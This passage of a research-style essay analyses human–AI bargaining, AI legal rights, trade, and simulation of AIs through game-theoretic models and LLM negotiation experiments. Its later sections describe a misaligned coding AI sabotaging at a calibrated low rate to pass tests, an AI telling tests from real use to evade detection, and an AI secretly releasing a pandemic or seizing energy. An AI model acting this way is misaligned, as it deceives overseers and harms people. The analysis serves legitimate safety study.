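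More capable models had a clearer advantage in avoiding mistakes. A weak negotiator can lose by accepting a bad deal, even if its opponent does nothing clever. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the top models realized 98.9 per cent of the possible surplus, compared with 91.0 per cent for the weakest group. The weakest group also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of these negotiations, while the top models did so in none of them. When the three companies' top models faced each other, they agreed to such contracts in 3 of 1,440 negotiations, each time with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

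In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found large gaps between nine models that bargained over electronics, vehicles and houses. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest overall and GPT-3.5 the weakest. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, its average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on the seller, but when it was the seller, the discount varied by only 2.6 points depending on the buyer. In a separate test of six Qwen2.5 models that differed only in size, larger models got better prices in both roles.

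However, a seller that gets better prices can still earn less overall. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per sale of any seller but closed few deals, so its total profit was lower than that of several others. A failed negotiation in a shop loses one sale, but if failure meant war, a negotiator that won better terms by risking more failures could leave its own side worse off.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded people's real belongings in an online marketplace. In December 2025, 69 employees each received a budget of 100 dollars and told an agent what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then traded without further human input. Anthropic ran four versions of the market. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

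The mean price was about $20. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. In one case, Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. The agents chose their own trading partners, so part of the price difference may come from finding better opportunities rather than from bargaining.

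The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals by Opus at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku at 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Humans bargaining with a much more capable AI might likewise accept a poor division without realizing a better one was possible.

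### Models compared with people

There is less evidence about how models do against humans. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people, language models and agents that calculate the best move from probabilities in the same trading game. The calculating agents bargained hardest and often rejected offers. The language models made cautious offers and accepted most of those they received, while people made concessions out of a sense of fairness. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that people asked for more than the models and were refused more often. Groups of people and groups of models ended up with similar total gains.

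Models that accept most offers would probably do badly against people who hold out, but that comparison does not test this, because people and models played in separate groups. Liang and Xu describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which language models acted as suppliers and bargained with human retailers. The results resembled bargaining between two humans in many ways, but the models needed guidance on the lowest profit to accept before they bargained consistently.

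People can also use a model on their own side. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied players who could have a model advise them, comment on their plans or bargain for them, and found an advantage in letting it bargain. If humans let a model bargain for them against a misaligned AI, they would narrow the gap in skill and speed, but the result would depend on whether that model was loyal to them.

### From small trades to high stakes

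These experiments measure how agents divide a surplus, but they leave out most of what makes a bargain between humans and AI dangerous. Liang and Xu set both fallbacks to zero, and in the other trading experiments a side that found no deal kept its money or goods. No agent could seize what it failed to buy or make its opponent's fallback worse, so the experiments don't show how agents would use force to change what there is to divide.

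These experiments also provide little evidence about when bargaining fails. Models reached a deal in 98.9 per cent of Liang and Xu's negotiations and in at least 97.5 per cent of trials in each condition Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested. Companies train their models to be helpful, and these models were bargaining for someone else over sums that did not affect them. A model that expected to lose its goals if it conceded might be much less agreeable.

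The bargaining model gives a rough idea of what the measured gap in skill could be worth in a larger dispute. If humans and an AI had even odds in a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources, an extra 17 per cent of the surplus from better negotiating would be only 3.4 per cent of the total. Raising the AI's chance of winning by 17 percentage points would bring it 13.6 per cent. If the war would destroy four fifths of the resources, the two figures would be reversed, making negotiating skill worth four times as much as the same improvement in the odds.

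## Trade and legal rights as alternatives to conflict

Patience and bargaining skill affect how two sides divide what they have. Trade can increase the total, and Salib and Goldstein argue that it could give humans and AI systems enough reason to keep the peace. Trade depends on the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, so they propose giving AIs these rights, which corporations already have.

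Threats of punishment alone would not deter an AI from attacking people if it expects its owner to delete it anyway, because it has nothing more to lose unless it is given rights.

### Why a right not to be deleted is fragile

Salib and Goldstein model a law that would stop owners from deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent, but would still let them decide what it works on. In the model, humans can exploit the AI by making it work almost entirely for them, or ignore it and let it pursue its own goals. The AI can attack or obey. The AI's payoff comes first in each entry.

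| Basic rights | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

An exploited AI gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. Humans get 3,500 by exploiting an obedient AI and 3,000 by ignoring it, so they exploit it. These choices form the game's only equilibrium. In the state-of-nature game, an AI that did not fight back got nothing, so the new law in effect transfers 1,500 to it from humans.

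This peace depends on humans continuing to exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it would do better by attacking, which would give it a payoff of 5,000.

The transfer must be more than 1,000, or the AI will attack, and less than 2,000, or humans will prefer to ignore the AI. If a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer satisfies both sides. A transfer of more than 1,000 would leave humans with less than 2,999, so they would do better by ignoring the AI, which would then attack.

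The failure is more gradual than this suggests. With a transfer of 1,001, the altered game has a mixed-strategy equilibrium in which the AI attacks with a probability of about 0.2 per cent. If a lone attacker gets 3,500, the probability of an attack under the same transfer is about a third. The calculation also assumes that exploiting an obedient AI wastes as much as attacking a defenceless one. If exploitation wasted less, there would be more to share, and a transfer might work.

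Salib and Goldstein's stronger objection is that humans lose whatever the AI gains from these rights, so humans have a reason to withdraw the rights later. The more generous the rights, the stronger that reason is. An AI that expects to lose its rights faces the state-of-nature game again, and humans who expect the AI to grow stronger have a further reason to attack early.

### How contracts change the incentives

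Contracts can benefit both sides. Suppose an AI offers to design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. But either side might take what it was promised and give nothing back. The next table applies Salib and Goldstein's payoffs for an ordinary sale to this trade, again with the AI's payoff first.

| Who keeps the deal | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
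| Both | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only humans | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Only the AI | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without a contract, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither side keeps the deal. A contract lets the victim of a breach sue for damages. This reduces the payoff from cheating from 5 to 2, so both sides do better by keeping the deal.

Humans and AI could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Their contracts must instead be small enough for ordinary courts to handle.

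A single trade is worth 3 to each side, and a successful attack is worth 5,000. But an attack ends all trade, while peaceful partners can keep trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would only raise the number of trades needed. That is true only if both sides are very patient. With a discount factor of 0.99 per trade, even an endless series of trades is worth only 300. The discount factor must be above 0.9994 for trade to be worth more than 5,000. Such patience is plausible if thousands of trades happen every day, but much less plausible if each trade takes a month.

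The model also gives an attacker a total of 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if the attack cancelled its earlier gains from trade. An AI that could keep those gains would compare the attack only with future trade, and would attack as soon as it expected fewer than 1,667 more trades. Peace therefore depends on both sides expecting trade to remain useful for a long time, and Salib and Goldstein accept that trade must have no fixed end.

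Even then, contracts turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which mutual attack is still an equilibrium. If future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance that the other side will trade is enough.

### The rest of the legal package

An AI that could not own what it earned would gain little from contracts. It would also need the right to sue for damage, since otherwise people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

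Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs every right that people have. They oppose rights to self-improvement and unsupervised copying, because either could quickly change the balance of power. They also oppose broad privacy rights, which would make an AI's strength harder to judge. They take no firm position on voting, but note that foreign companies often have secure contracts without being able to vote.

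*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving an AI permanent ownership of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of the computers it needs to run. That would be hard to reconcile with the off-switch that Salib and Goldstein want to keep as a deterrent. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests a possible compromise, since people can take an AI offline for a time without harming it permanently.

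An AI could use its earnings to buy chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model war is certain without AI rights, so rights cannot make it more likely. But rights could make a later war worse if they let an AI of moderate power become strong enough to win easily. Salib and Goldstein also assume that the starting point is a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, humans and AI might have stayed at peace without rights, and granting them could then arm an AI that had posed little danger.

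To reduce this risk, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs might have to report how they used their computing power, for example, and stay out of weapons and politics. Courts would base fines on how much a violation helped an AI gain power, since the violation might not yet have harmed anyone.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes violence less likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of war find less conflict between countries that depend on each other economically. In all these cases, however, both sides were human, and neither could do all of the other's work for itself.

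### Whether law matters in a fight

One objection is that law is irrelevant when either side could destroy the other. Some scholars of international relations argue that states obey international law only when it suits them, because nobody can enforce it. Others argue that neighbours often cooperate without formal law, which suggests that humans and AIs would respect each other's property without it if doing so benefited them.

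Salib and Goldstein reply that people who follow the law would make many of the decisions leading to a conflict. A judge would be unlikely to enforce an AI's contract without legal authority to do so, even if enforcing it seemed sensible. Few companies would voluntarily give an outdated system its own bank account. Informal cooperation works best in small communities where people deal with each other repeatedly, and an economy full of AIs would not be such a community.

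They add that law could help even without changing the payoffs. A public grant of rights could give each side a reason to expect the other to cooperate. Granting rights while AIs were still weak would be especially convincing, because humans would be giving up labor they could have taken without paying.

But Salib and Goldstein say that humans could easily unite to cancel the rights after a frightening attack. That may reassure humans, but it makes the rights less dependable for AIs, since an AI might lose them because of something another AI did. And law affects an AI's choices only while the AI has something to gain from trade or to fear from war.

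### What humans could still sell

People might still have useful work to offer an AI that was better than them at everything, because they could have a comparative advantage in some tasks, meaning that they would give up less to do those tasks than the AI would. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could complete her own tax return in half an hour, giving up $500 in earnings. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer saves $200 by hiring the accountant, even though she could complete the return faster herself.

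In the same way, an AI that wanted only to find prime numbers might hire people to maintain its computers, even if its own robots were better at it, because the robots would use computing power that the AI could have spent on finding primes. In return, the AI could give people something it could easily provide, such as the formula for a vaccine. The more valuable its computing power became, the more it would gain by hiring people.

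Whether an AI benefits from trading with people depends on which resource it is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips can save some by having people do part of its work. But people do need energy. An AI short of energy would do the work itself if it could do so using less energy than people, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a reason to seize the energy supply and let people starve.

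A commenter on *AI alignment through comparative advantage*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that an AI, unlike a person, can increase the amount of work it can do by adding hardware. Its hardware is still limited at any moment, which leaves some room for trade. But an AI that could turn land and energy into more chips would have a use for resources that people need to live.

Comparative advantage also does not show that trading is better than stealing. As a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Comparative advantage and AI* points out, the theorem shows that two parties can do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone, but one of them might do better by killing the other and taking its goods. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* applies this to European settlers, who could gain from trade with Native Americans but might gain more by taking their land.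 Whether an AI would prefer trade therefore depends on both how useful people are to it and how much it would lose in a fight.

### Would humans be better off than before AI?

When a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything, Salib and Goldstein replied that much depends on whether humans keep an absolute or comparative advantage in something. Mohseni uses a model with six main parameters to ask how large that advantage would have to be for both sides to be better off than they would be without each other. He calls such a relationship a mutualism, a term from biology. His benchmark for humans is their welfare before AI, so they could live in peace with AI and still be no better off.

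| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability | How much the AI achieves towards its own goal with each unit of resources |
| Independence | The fraction of its output the AI could keep up without humans |
| Cost of conflict to humans | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| Cost of conflict to the AI | The output the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
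| Bargaining power | The AI's advantage in dividing the gains, from 0 to 1 |
| Alignment | The weight the AI puts on human welfare compared with its own goal, from 0 to 1 |

Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share *x*, their welfare is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and *s* was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive, so that *s* is 5, humans reach the same welfare with a share of 0.2.

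An AI that cares nothing for humans will leave them this share only if it gains by doing so:

1. Without humans, the AI keeps all the resources but produces only a fraction of its full output, equal to its independence.
2. With human help, it works at full productivity but keeps only 0.8 of the resources, so it produces 0.8 of the most it could.
3. Cooperation is therefore better for the AI only if its independence is below 0.8.

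This calculation assumes that a share of 0.2 is enough to keep human labour and institutions going. The AI's capability does not affect the result, because greater capability raises its output by the same proportion with or without humans. In Mohseni's model, therefore, an AI can become extremely capable and still have a reason to trade, as Salib and Goldstein argue.

The two analyses differ on how much reason the AI needs to choose trade over conflict. Suppose human help raises the AI's output from 90 to 100 per cent of its maximum. Humans still have a comparative advantage, but the AI will give up at most 10 per cent of the resources for their help, which is half of what humans need to be as well off as before.

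Humans can also gain a larger share if they can inflict losses on the AI in a conflict, because the AI will then give up resources to avoid those losses as well as to keep human help. To get their 0.2 share, humans need to be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's potential output if its independence is 0.9, and more than a fifth if it is fully independent.

This leverage shrinks if the AI becomes more productive while the damage humans can do stays the same. If humans could destroy 3 units when the AI's maximum output was 10, they would threaten 30 per cent of it, enough to protect their share. If the maximum rose to 100, the same damage would be only 3 per cent. A peace that depended entirely on such threats would also not be a mutualism, because the AI would do better without humans.

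Even when an agreement that benefits both sides is possible, humans may not get it. The next table gives results for an AI with an independence of only 0.2 that does not care about humans. It assumes that humans would lose half their pre-AI welfare if bargaining failed, and that human institutions need a share of at least 0.05 to keep working.

| AI's bargaining power | Humans' share | Human welfare (0.63 before AI) |
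|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Nearly 1 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

In the last row, humans get only half of the welfare they had before AI, although the AI would lose most of its output without them. They accept because they would do no better if bargaining broke down. Mohseni solved the model for more than 16,000 parameter combinations. In 62 per cent of them, an agreement that left both sides better off was possible even if the AI did not care about humans, but bargaining produced one in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not forecasts.

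### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once an AI is fully independent and has nothing to fear from conflict, it gains nothing by trading with humans. In the example, leaving them a share of 0.2 costs it 0.2 times its capability in output. It will do so only if it puts enough weight on the 0.63 of welfare that humans gain. If *k* is capability, the weight must be greater than

0.2*k* / (0.2*k* + 0.63)

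This minimum holds for any method of bargaining. Mohseni shows that the AI must care somewhat more if it has nearly all the bargaining power.

| AI's capability | Minimum weight on human welfare | Weight needed if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The required weight rises because a more capable AI gives up more of its own goal with each unit of resources it leaves to humans. The figures depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs, so 0.76 does not mean that an AI must be "76 per cent aligned".

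The rise towards 1 also assumes that the AI has what Mohseni calls insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources must become ever more valuable to it compared with its value to humans. An AI that always wanted more primes might have such goals, but one that wanted a fixed number would not. About 42 per cent of the combinations required a weight of 0.9 or more with insatiable goals, but none did when Mohseni solved the model again with goals whose value did not grow with capability. Limiting what an AI wants may therefore be an alternative to making it care almost entirely about people.

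Training may also lead an AI to care about something measurable, such as reported satisfaction, instead of human welfare itself. If an AI puts a weight of 0.97 on a measure that is half human welfare and half a constant it cannot affect, then under Mohseni's formula it behaves like an AI that puts a weight of about 0.94 on welfare itself, which is too low at a capability of 100.

### Why competing suppliers lose their leverage

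So far the model has treated humanity as one bargainer. If instead several identical groups of people can provide an input the AI needs, such as chip maintenance, they will undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had if bargaining failed. Mohseni proves that this happens however badly the AI needs the input. The result is similar to one in economics, in which wages fall to the cost of the computing power that could replace a worker.

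Competition among AIs instead raises the human share. If several AIs bid for human help and only one can have it, they raise their offers until the winner does no better than it would without that help. No AI will bid more than this, so if each AI's independence is 0.9, humans can get at most 0.1 of the resources, however many AIs compete.

To keep their leverage, human suppliers would have to act together or control something the AI could not get elsewhere. Controlling the chip supply might achieve this, but the benefit would go to whoever controlled it. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI needs. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches 0.92, even if the AI puts no weight on human welfare. For the rest of the population to do as well, the AI must put a weight of 0.81 on human welfare when its independence is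 only 0.5. This gap comes from the assumption that the rest of the population bargains less effectively and would lose more in a conflict.

The result also complicates Salib and Goldstein's proposal. Billions of separate contracts would give an AI many reasons to avoid conflict, but they would also let it play its suppliers off against each other.

### Would an AI that did not need humans leave them alone?

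In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) supports legal rights for AIs partly because most goals give an AI no reason to prefer crime to trade. An AI of roughly human ability that wanted paperclips, for example, could make more of them by running a business than by committing crimes and risking deactivation. In the discussion below the piece, he argues that the danger need not grow as humans lose influence, because AIs would have less need to harm them even as doing so became easier. Modern people rarely need to fight hunter-gatherers, who have little power to get in their way. He also expects economic growth to let humans retire comfortably even if AIs own most of the wealth.

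Mohseni agrees that humans would keep their earlier welfare if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. But an AI could make them worse off without being hostile, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. People in the United States were not hostile to horses and mules when they replaced them with tractors and motor vehicles, but the animals' population still fell by more than half.

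People may want the power to correct an AI as well as a comfortable income. Mohseni shows that, in that case, even an AI with limited goals must care about people to some degree. It must care more if oversight works well, because reliable correction threatens its goals more.

Growth might also reduce the share of resources needed to support humans. Suppose the AI's capability rises from 10 to 100, and resources also become ten times more productive in human hands. Humans then need a share of only 0.02, and the minimum weight the AI must place on their welfare stays at 0.76 instead of rising to 0.97. Even then, an independent AI with no care for humans and no fear of conflict still gains by leaving them nothing. Mohseni also doubts that human needs can keep shrinking, since technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point.

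The remaining reply is that institutions could protect humans after they lost their economic value. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that the most important thing is a law that all parties accept, under which people could live on income from their property. Barnett likewise points out that people with very different aims usually live together peacefully under well-designed institutions.

In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes answers Barnett that those institutions work because nearly everyone wants to follow social norms. He gives the example of an AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. Even if it would lose everything when caught, it would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth on average. A society made up mainly of such agents would also struggle to find honest police and judges. Better detection could deter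 this particular crime, because the AI would lose wealth on average if the chance of getting caught were above 50 per cent.

Mohseni asks who would enforce the law once humans had lost their leverage. If the enforcers were other AIs, human safety would depend on how much those AIs cared about people. A commitment to obey the law built into each AI would itself be a form of alignment. Institutions could still help as long as AIs needed people or feared the losses people could inflict.

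Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could make that period last longer by forbidding AIs from improving at tasks that people still do better. In Mohseni's model, such a rule would help by keeping the AI's independence low, and he recommends monitoring independence separately from capability. But people would give up the benefits of better AI in those tasks, and, as with a cap on AI's power, rivals might not follow the rule.

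## Predicting the other side

Whether a side does better by attacking or by holding back often depends on what its opponent is about to do. In the stag hunt version of the state-of-nature game, peace gives each side 3,000 and mutual war gives each 1,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 2,500 and the other gets nothing. An AI that thinks humans are equally likely to attack or stay peaceful expects 1,750 on average from attacking and 1,500 from holding back, so it attacks. If it could foresee the humans' choice, it would make the same choice and get 2,000 on average, a gain of 250. Peaceful humans would gain far more from the AI's foresight, because they would get 3,000 instead of nothing.

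In the prisoner's dilemma version, the same foresight would be worth nothing to either side.

### Levels of reasoning

Even where prediction matters, a player can reason too far ahead. Economists study this with a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number is closest to two thirds of the average wins. They sort players by how many steps of reasoning each player takes.

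| Level | What the player assumes | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, and picks at random | 50 on average |
| 1 | Everyone else is at level 0 | 33 |
| 2 | Everyone else is at level 1 | 22 |
| 3 | Everyone else is at level 2 | 15 |

A player who kept reasoning this way forever would reach 0, and everyone choosing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium if players may pick any number in the range. But if everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 33, two thirds of the average is about 22, so a level 2 player wins. A level 3 player, who guesses 15, does worse because the best guess is only one step beyond the others.

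Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, review how people play a game in which each player tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. In experiments that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, students' guesses averaged 36.73, so the best guess was about 24. Nobody chose 0, the Nash equilibrium. When the students played again after seeing the results, their guesses fell towards 0, so a good guess in one round would have been too high in a later one.

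With only two players, the lower number always wins, so a player who chooses 0 cannot lose and doesn't need to predict anything. In one experiment, only 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of people at conferences on economics and the psychology of decisions chose 0. A more capable player has a clear advantage here because it only has to understand the rules, whereas in larger groups it also has to know how well the others understand them.

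### More computing power in a repeated game

A player with more computing power might work out its opponent's habits over many rounds. Ben-Porath's *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993) studies this by modeling the players as automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Tit for tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. A machine with more states can store more information about past moves and follow more complicated plans.

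Ben-Porath proves that, as both machines grow, the average payoff in a zero-sum game (where one side's gain is the other's loss) approaches what each side could expect from a single round between equals in computing power. This holds even if one machine's size is the square or the cube of the other's.

A coin game gives a rough idea of why predicting an opponent can take far more memory than the opponent uses. One player wins if two coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A machine with 40 states can repeat any pattern of 40 heads and tails, and there are about a trillion such patterns. If its owner picks one at random, an opponent would need about a trillion states to remember the whole pattern. An opponent with 1,600 states, the square of 40, can remember only about ten tosses.

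The theorem suggests that a large advantage in computing power may give a player little benefit in a long, purely hostile contest. But it assumes that the weaker player makes the best possible use of its limited power, which people often fail to do. It also concerns average results over very many rounds, while a war might end after one surprise.

### Extorting an opponent who adapts

In games that are not zero-sum, a player can gain by understanding how its opponent learns. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that let a player "unilaterally enforce a linear relationship" between the two players' scores, as *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) puts it. Some of these strategies are extortionate, which means they guarantee that the extorter's surplus (its payoff above what mutual defection would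 bring) is a fixed multiple of the opponent's.

Suppose the two sides play the original state-of-nature game repeatedly, and an attack does damage but does not end the game. The payoffs, in thousands, are 3 each for peace, 1 each for mutual attack, and, if only one side attacks, 5 for the attacker and 0 for the other side. The following strategy gives the extorter three times its opponent's surplus.

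| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 85% |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 50% |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 27% |
| Neither cooperated | 0% |

If the opponent always cooperates, it gets about 1.91 per round and the extorter gets 3.73. If the opponent always defects, both end up with 1. In the long run, the extorter's gain above 1 is three times the opponent's, however complicated the opponent's strategy is. An opponent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise its own score will therefore end up cooperating every time, which is also the best result for the extorter.

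Press and Dyson found that this works much less well against a player with a theory of mind, one that understands how its own behaviour influences the other player. According to *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), the game then becomes an ultimatum. The opponent can accept its small share, or refuse and leave both players worse off. With the payoffs above, refusing lowers the opponent's payoff by 0.91 per round and the extorter's by 2.73. An extorter that notices this has a reason to offer fairer terms, but one that leaves its strategy running without monitoring the game will not respond.

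People do resist extortion. In the first laboratory test, by Hilbe and colleagues, extorters beat their human opponents but earned less than players with a generous strategy, because people cooperated with extorters only half as often. *Extortion outperforms generosity* found the opposite, so the experiments do not settle which strategy earns more against people.

Extortion also does poorly in evolving populations, where successful strategies spread. Two extorters who meet soon stop cooperating and get a payoff of 1 each, while a player who always cooperated in a population full of extorters would get 1.91. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund examine such populations in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012). They note that a host species may still be able to extort the organisms that live inside it, because hosts play against those organisms and not against each other.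 Humans and AI would also be separate populations, so the failure of extortion within a single population offers humans little reassurance.

No strategy is best against every opponent. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that performed well in every kind of setting. A player can therefore benefit from recognizing what sort of opponent it faces, even if it is no better at calculating.

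### Running a copy of the opponent

Humans can use copies of an AI to predict its behavior, even if it is cleverer than they are. They can place a copy in an invented situation, watch what it does, then change one detail and run it again, which an AI cannot do with humanity.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn its move. In the main example, Alice is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble share a profit of $50,000. If Bobble has instructed the AI to defect, it takes everything. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in isolation first, then trust it only if it cooperates. The table gives payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

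| Trust game | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates it first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without simulation, Bobble would defect if Alice trusted it, so she walks out and both get nothing. Simulation makes a better equilibrium possible:

1. Alice cannot simulate every time. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by trusting it blindly.
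2. She cannot always trust blindly either, since Bobble would then defect.
3. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating. By defecting, it gets 150 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. The two options are equally good when she trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five.
4. Blind trust saves Alice 7 but exposes her to a loss of 100 if the AI defects. She is indifferent when the chance of defection is 7 per cent.

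On average, Alice gets 16.25 and Bobble gets 25, so the side being examined gains more than the side examining it. An AI that wanted people to trust it would have a reason to make itself easy to simulate.

As long as the price of simulation is below 20, it affects how often Bobble, the AI, defects, but Alice simulates five times in six. If the price fell from 7 to 1, Bobble would defect only 1 per cent of the time and Alice's payoff would rise to 23.75. At a price of 15, Bobble would defect 15 per cent of the time and Alice would get 6.25. Above 20, simulation would not be worth buying, and Alice would walk out.

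Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study games in which one player can simulate the other. They prove that in a broad class of these games, where the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player, simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided it reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. This outcome isn't guaranteed, because as long as simulation reduces that payoff at all, there is another equilibrium in which the player who could simulate expects the other to defect, doesn't simulate it and refuses to deal with it.

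Simulation would not by itself solve the commitment problem that growing AI power creates. Running today's system shows how it would act today. To learn whether it would keep a promise after becoming powerful, humans would have to convince a copy that it was already powerful. Otherwise they would have to wait and test a later version, when humans might have less power to act on the result.

### When simulation hurts

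In a zero-sum game, simulation can only help the player who runs it. It can also help a player get a larger share of a bargain. If humans could rerun an AI with different offers until they found the lowest one it would accept, they could offer that and keep the rest. An AI that expected this would have a reason to prevent anyone from copying it, even if it had no plans to attack.

The ability to simulate the other side can leave both sides worse off. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, a founder invites a partner to join a business that would earn each of them 100. The partner would keep the profits in an account with a four-letter password. The founder would not try to guess the password at random, because that would almost certainly lead to prison. But if the founder could easily simulate the partner's choice of password, the founder could steal the money. The partner foresees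 this and refuses to join, so both get nothing. Similarly, an AI whose every choice people could predict might be unable to keep a secret for its owner, or to work safely with anyone who held a copy of it. In the game of chicken, simulation can also harm the side that uses it, because the opponent can drive on knowing that the simulating driver will foresee this and swerve.

These results assume that simulation reveals the AI's exact move. If the AI chooses at random, simulating it might reveal only the probability of each move. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that simulation then stops helping in a simple trust game. The AI's owner can make it cooperate less often, until Alice barely breaks even by trusting it and has no reason to simulate it.

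Cooperation becomes possible again if Alice can also trust the AI partially, for example by accepting a lower profit in return for better protection against theft. In the example, the owner then has to keep the AI's rate of cooperation at about 88 per cent most of the time, because Alice would switch to partial trust if the rate were any lower. People may therefore get more from testing an AI if they can widen its permissions in stages instead of choosing between full access and none.

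### Testing an AI that behaves strategically

Developers usually simulate an AI by testing it before release. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) consider a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 real tasks only if the tests turn up no flaws. On each test or task, the AI can write secure code or plant a flaw. Before testing, the company believes there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI is misaligned.

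If a misaligned AI always planted flaws in 1 per cent of tasks, it would almost never pass, and fewer than 1 in 20,000 of the AIs that passed would be misaligned. But a strategic AI would choose how often to plant flaws. Suppose it cannot tell tests from real tasks, gains 1 for each flaw it plants in real use and gains nothing from secure code. Its best plan is to plant a flaw in about one task in a thousand. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing, and if it passes, it plants about ten flaws in the 10,000 real tasks.

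About 27 per cent of the AIs with the same clean test record would therefore now be misaligned. Running 10,000 tests would not lower that figure, since a misaligned AI would respond by misbehaving less often. It would still reduce the expected harm from ten flaws to one, because even an AI that escaped detection would have to behave well nearly all the time.

The incentive to misbehave also depends on what the AI gets from honest work. Under the paper's formula, an AI that valued a secure piece of code even a thousandth as much as a planted flaw would plant no flaws, because the risk of losing 10,000 useful tasks would outweigh the gain. A small reward for cooperation can thus be very effective at deterring misbehavior when combined with tests the AI cannot recognize.

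An AI that can tell a test from real use can pass every test and then plant a flaw in every real task, and no number of extra tests will expose it. Recognizing real use only some of the time may be enough. If real tasks often contain an unmistakable sign that they are real, the AI can behave well until it sees one. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, add that for testing to work, the AI must also be unable to remember whether it has already been through a test, since that memory would help it work out whether the current task is one.

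As AI becomes more capable, it will probably get better at noticing such differences. It could also help people build more realistic tests, and nobody knows which effect will be stronger. Either way, humans would lose most of this advantage against an AI they could not copy, such as a rival country's system or one that kept learning after escaping their control.

### How well AI systems predict people

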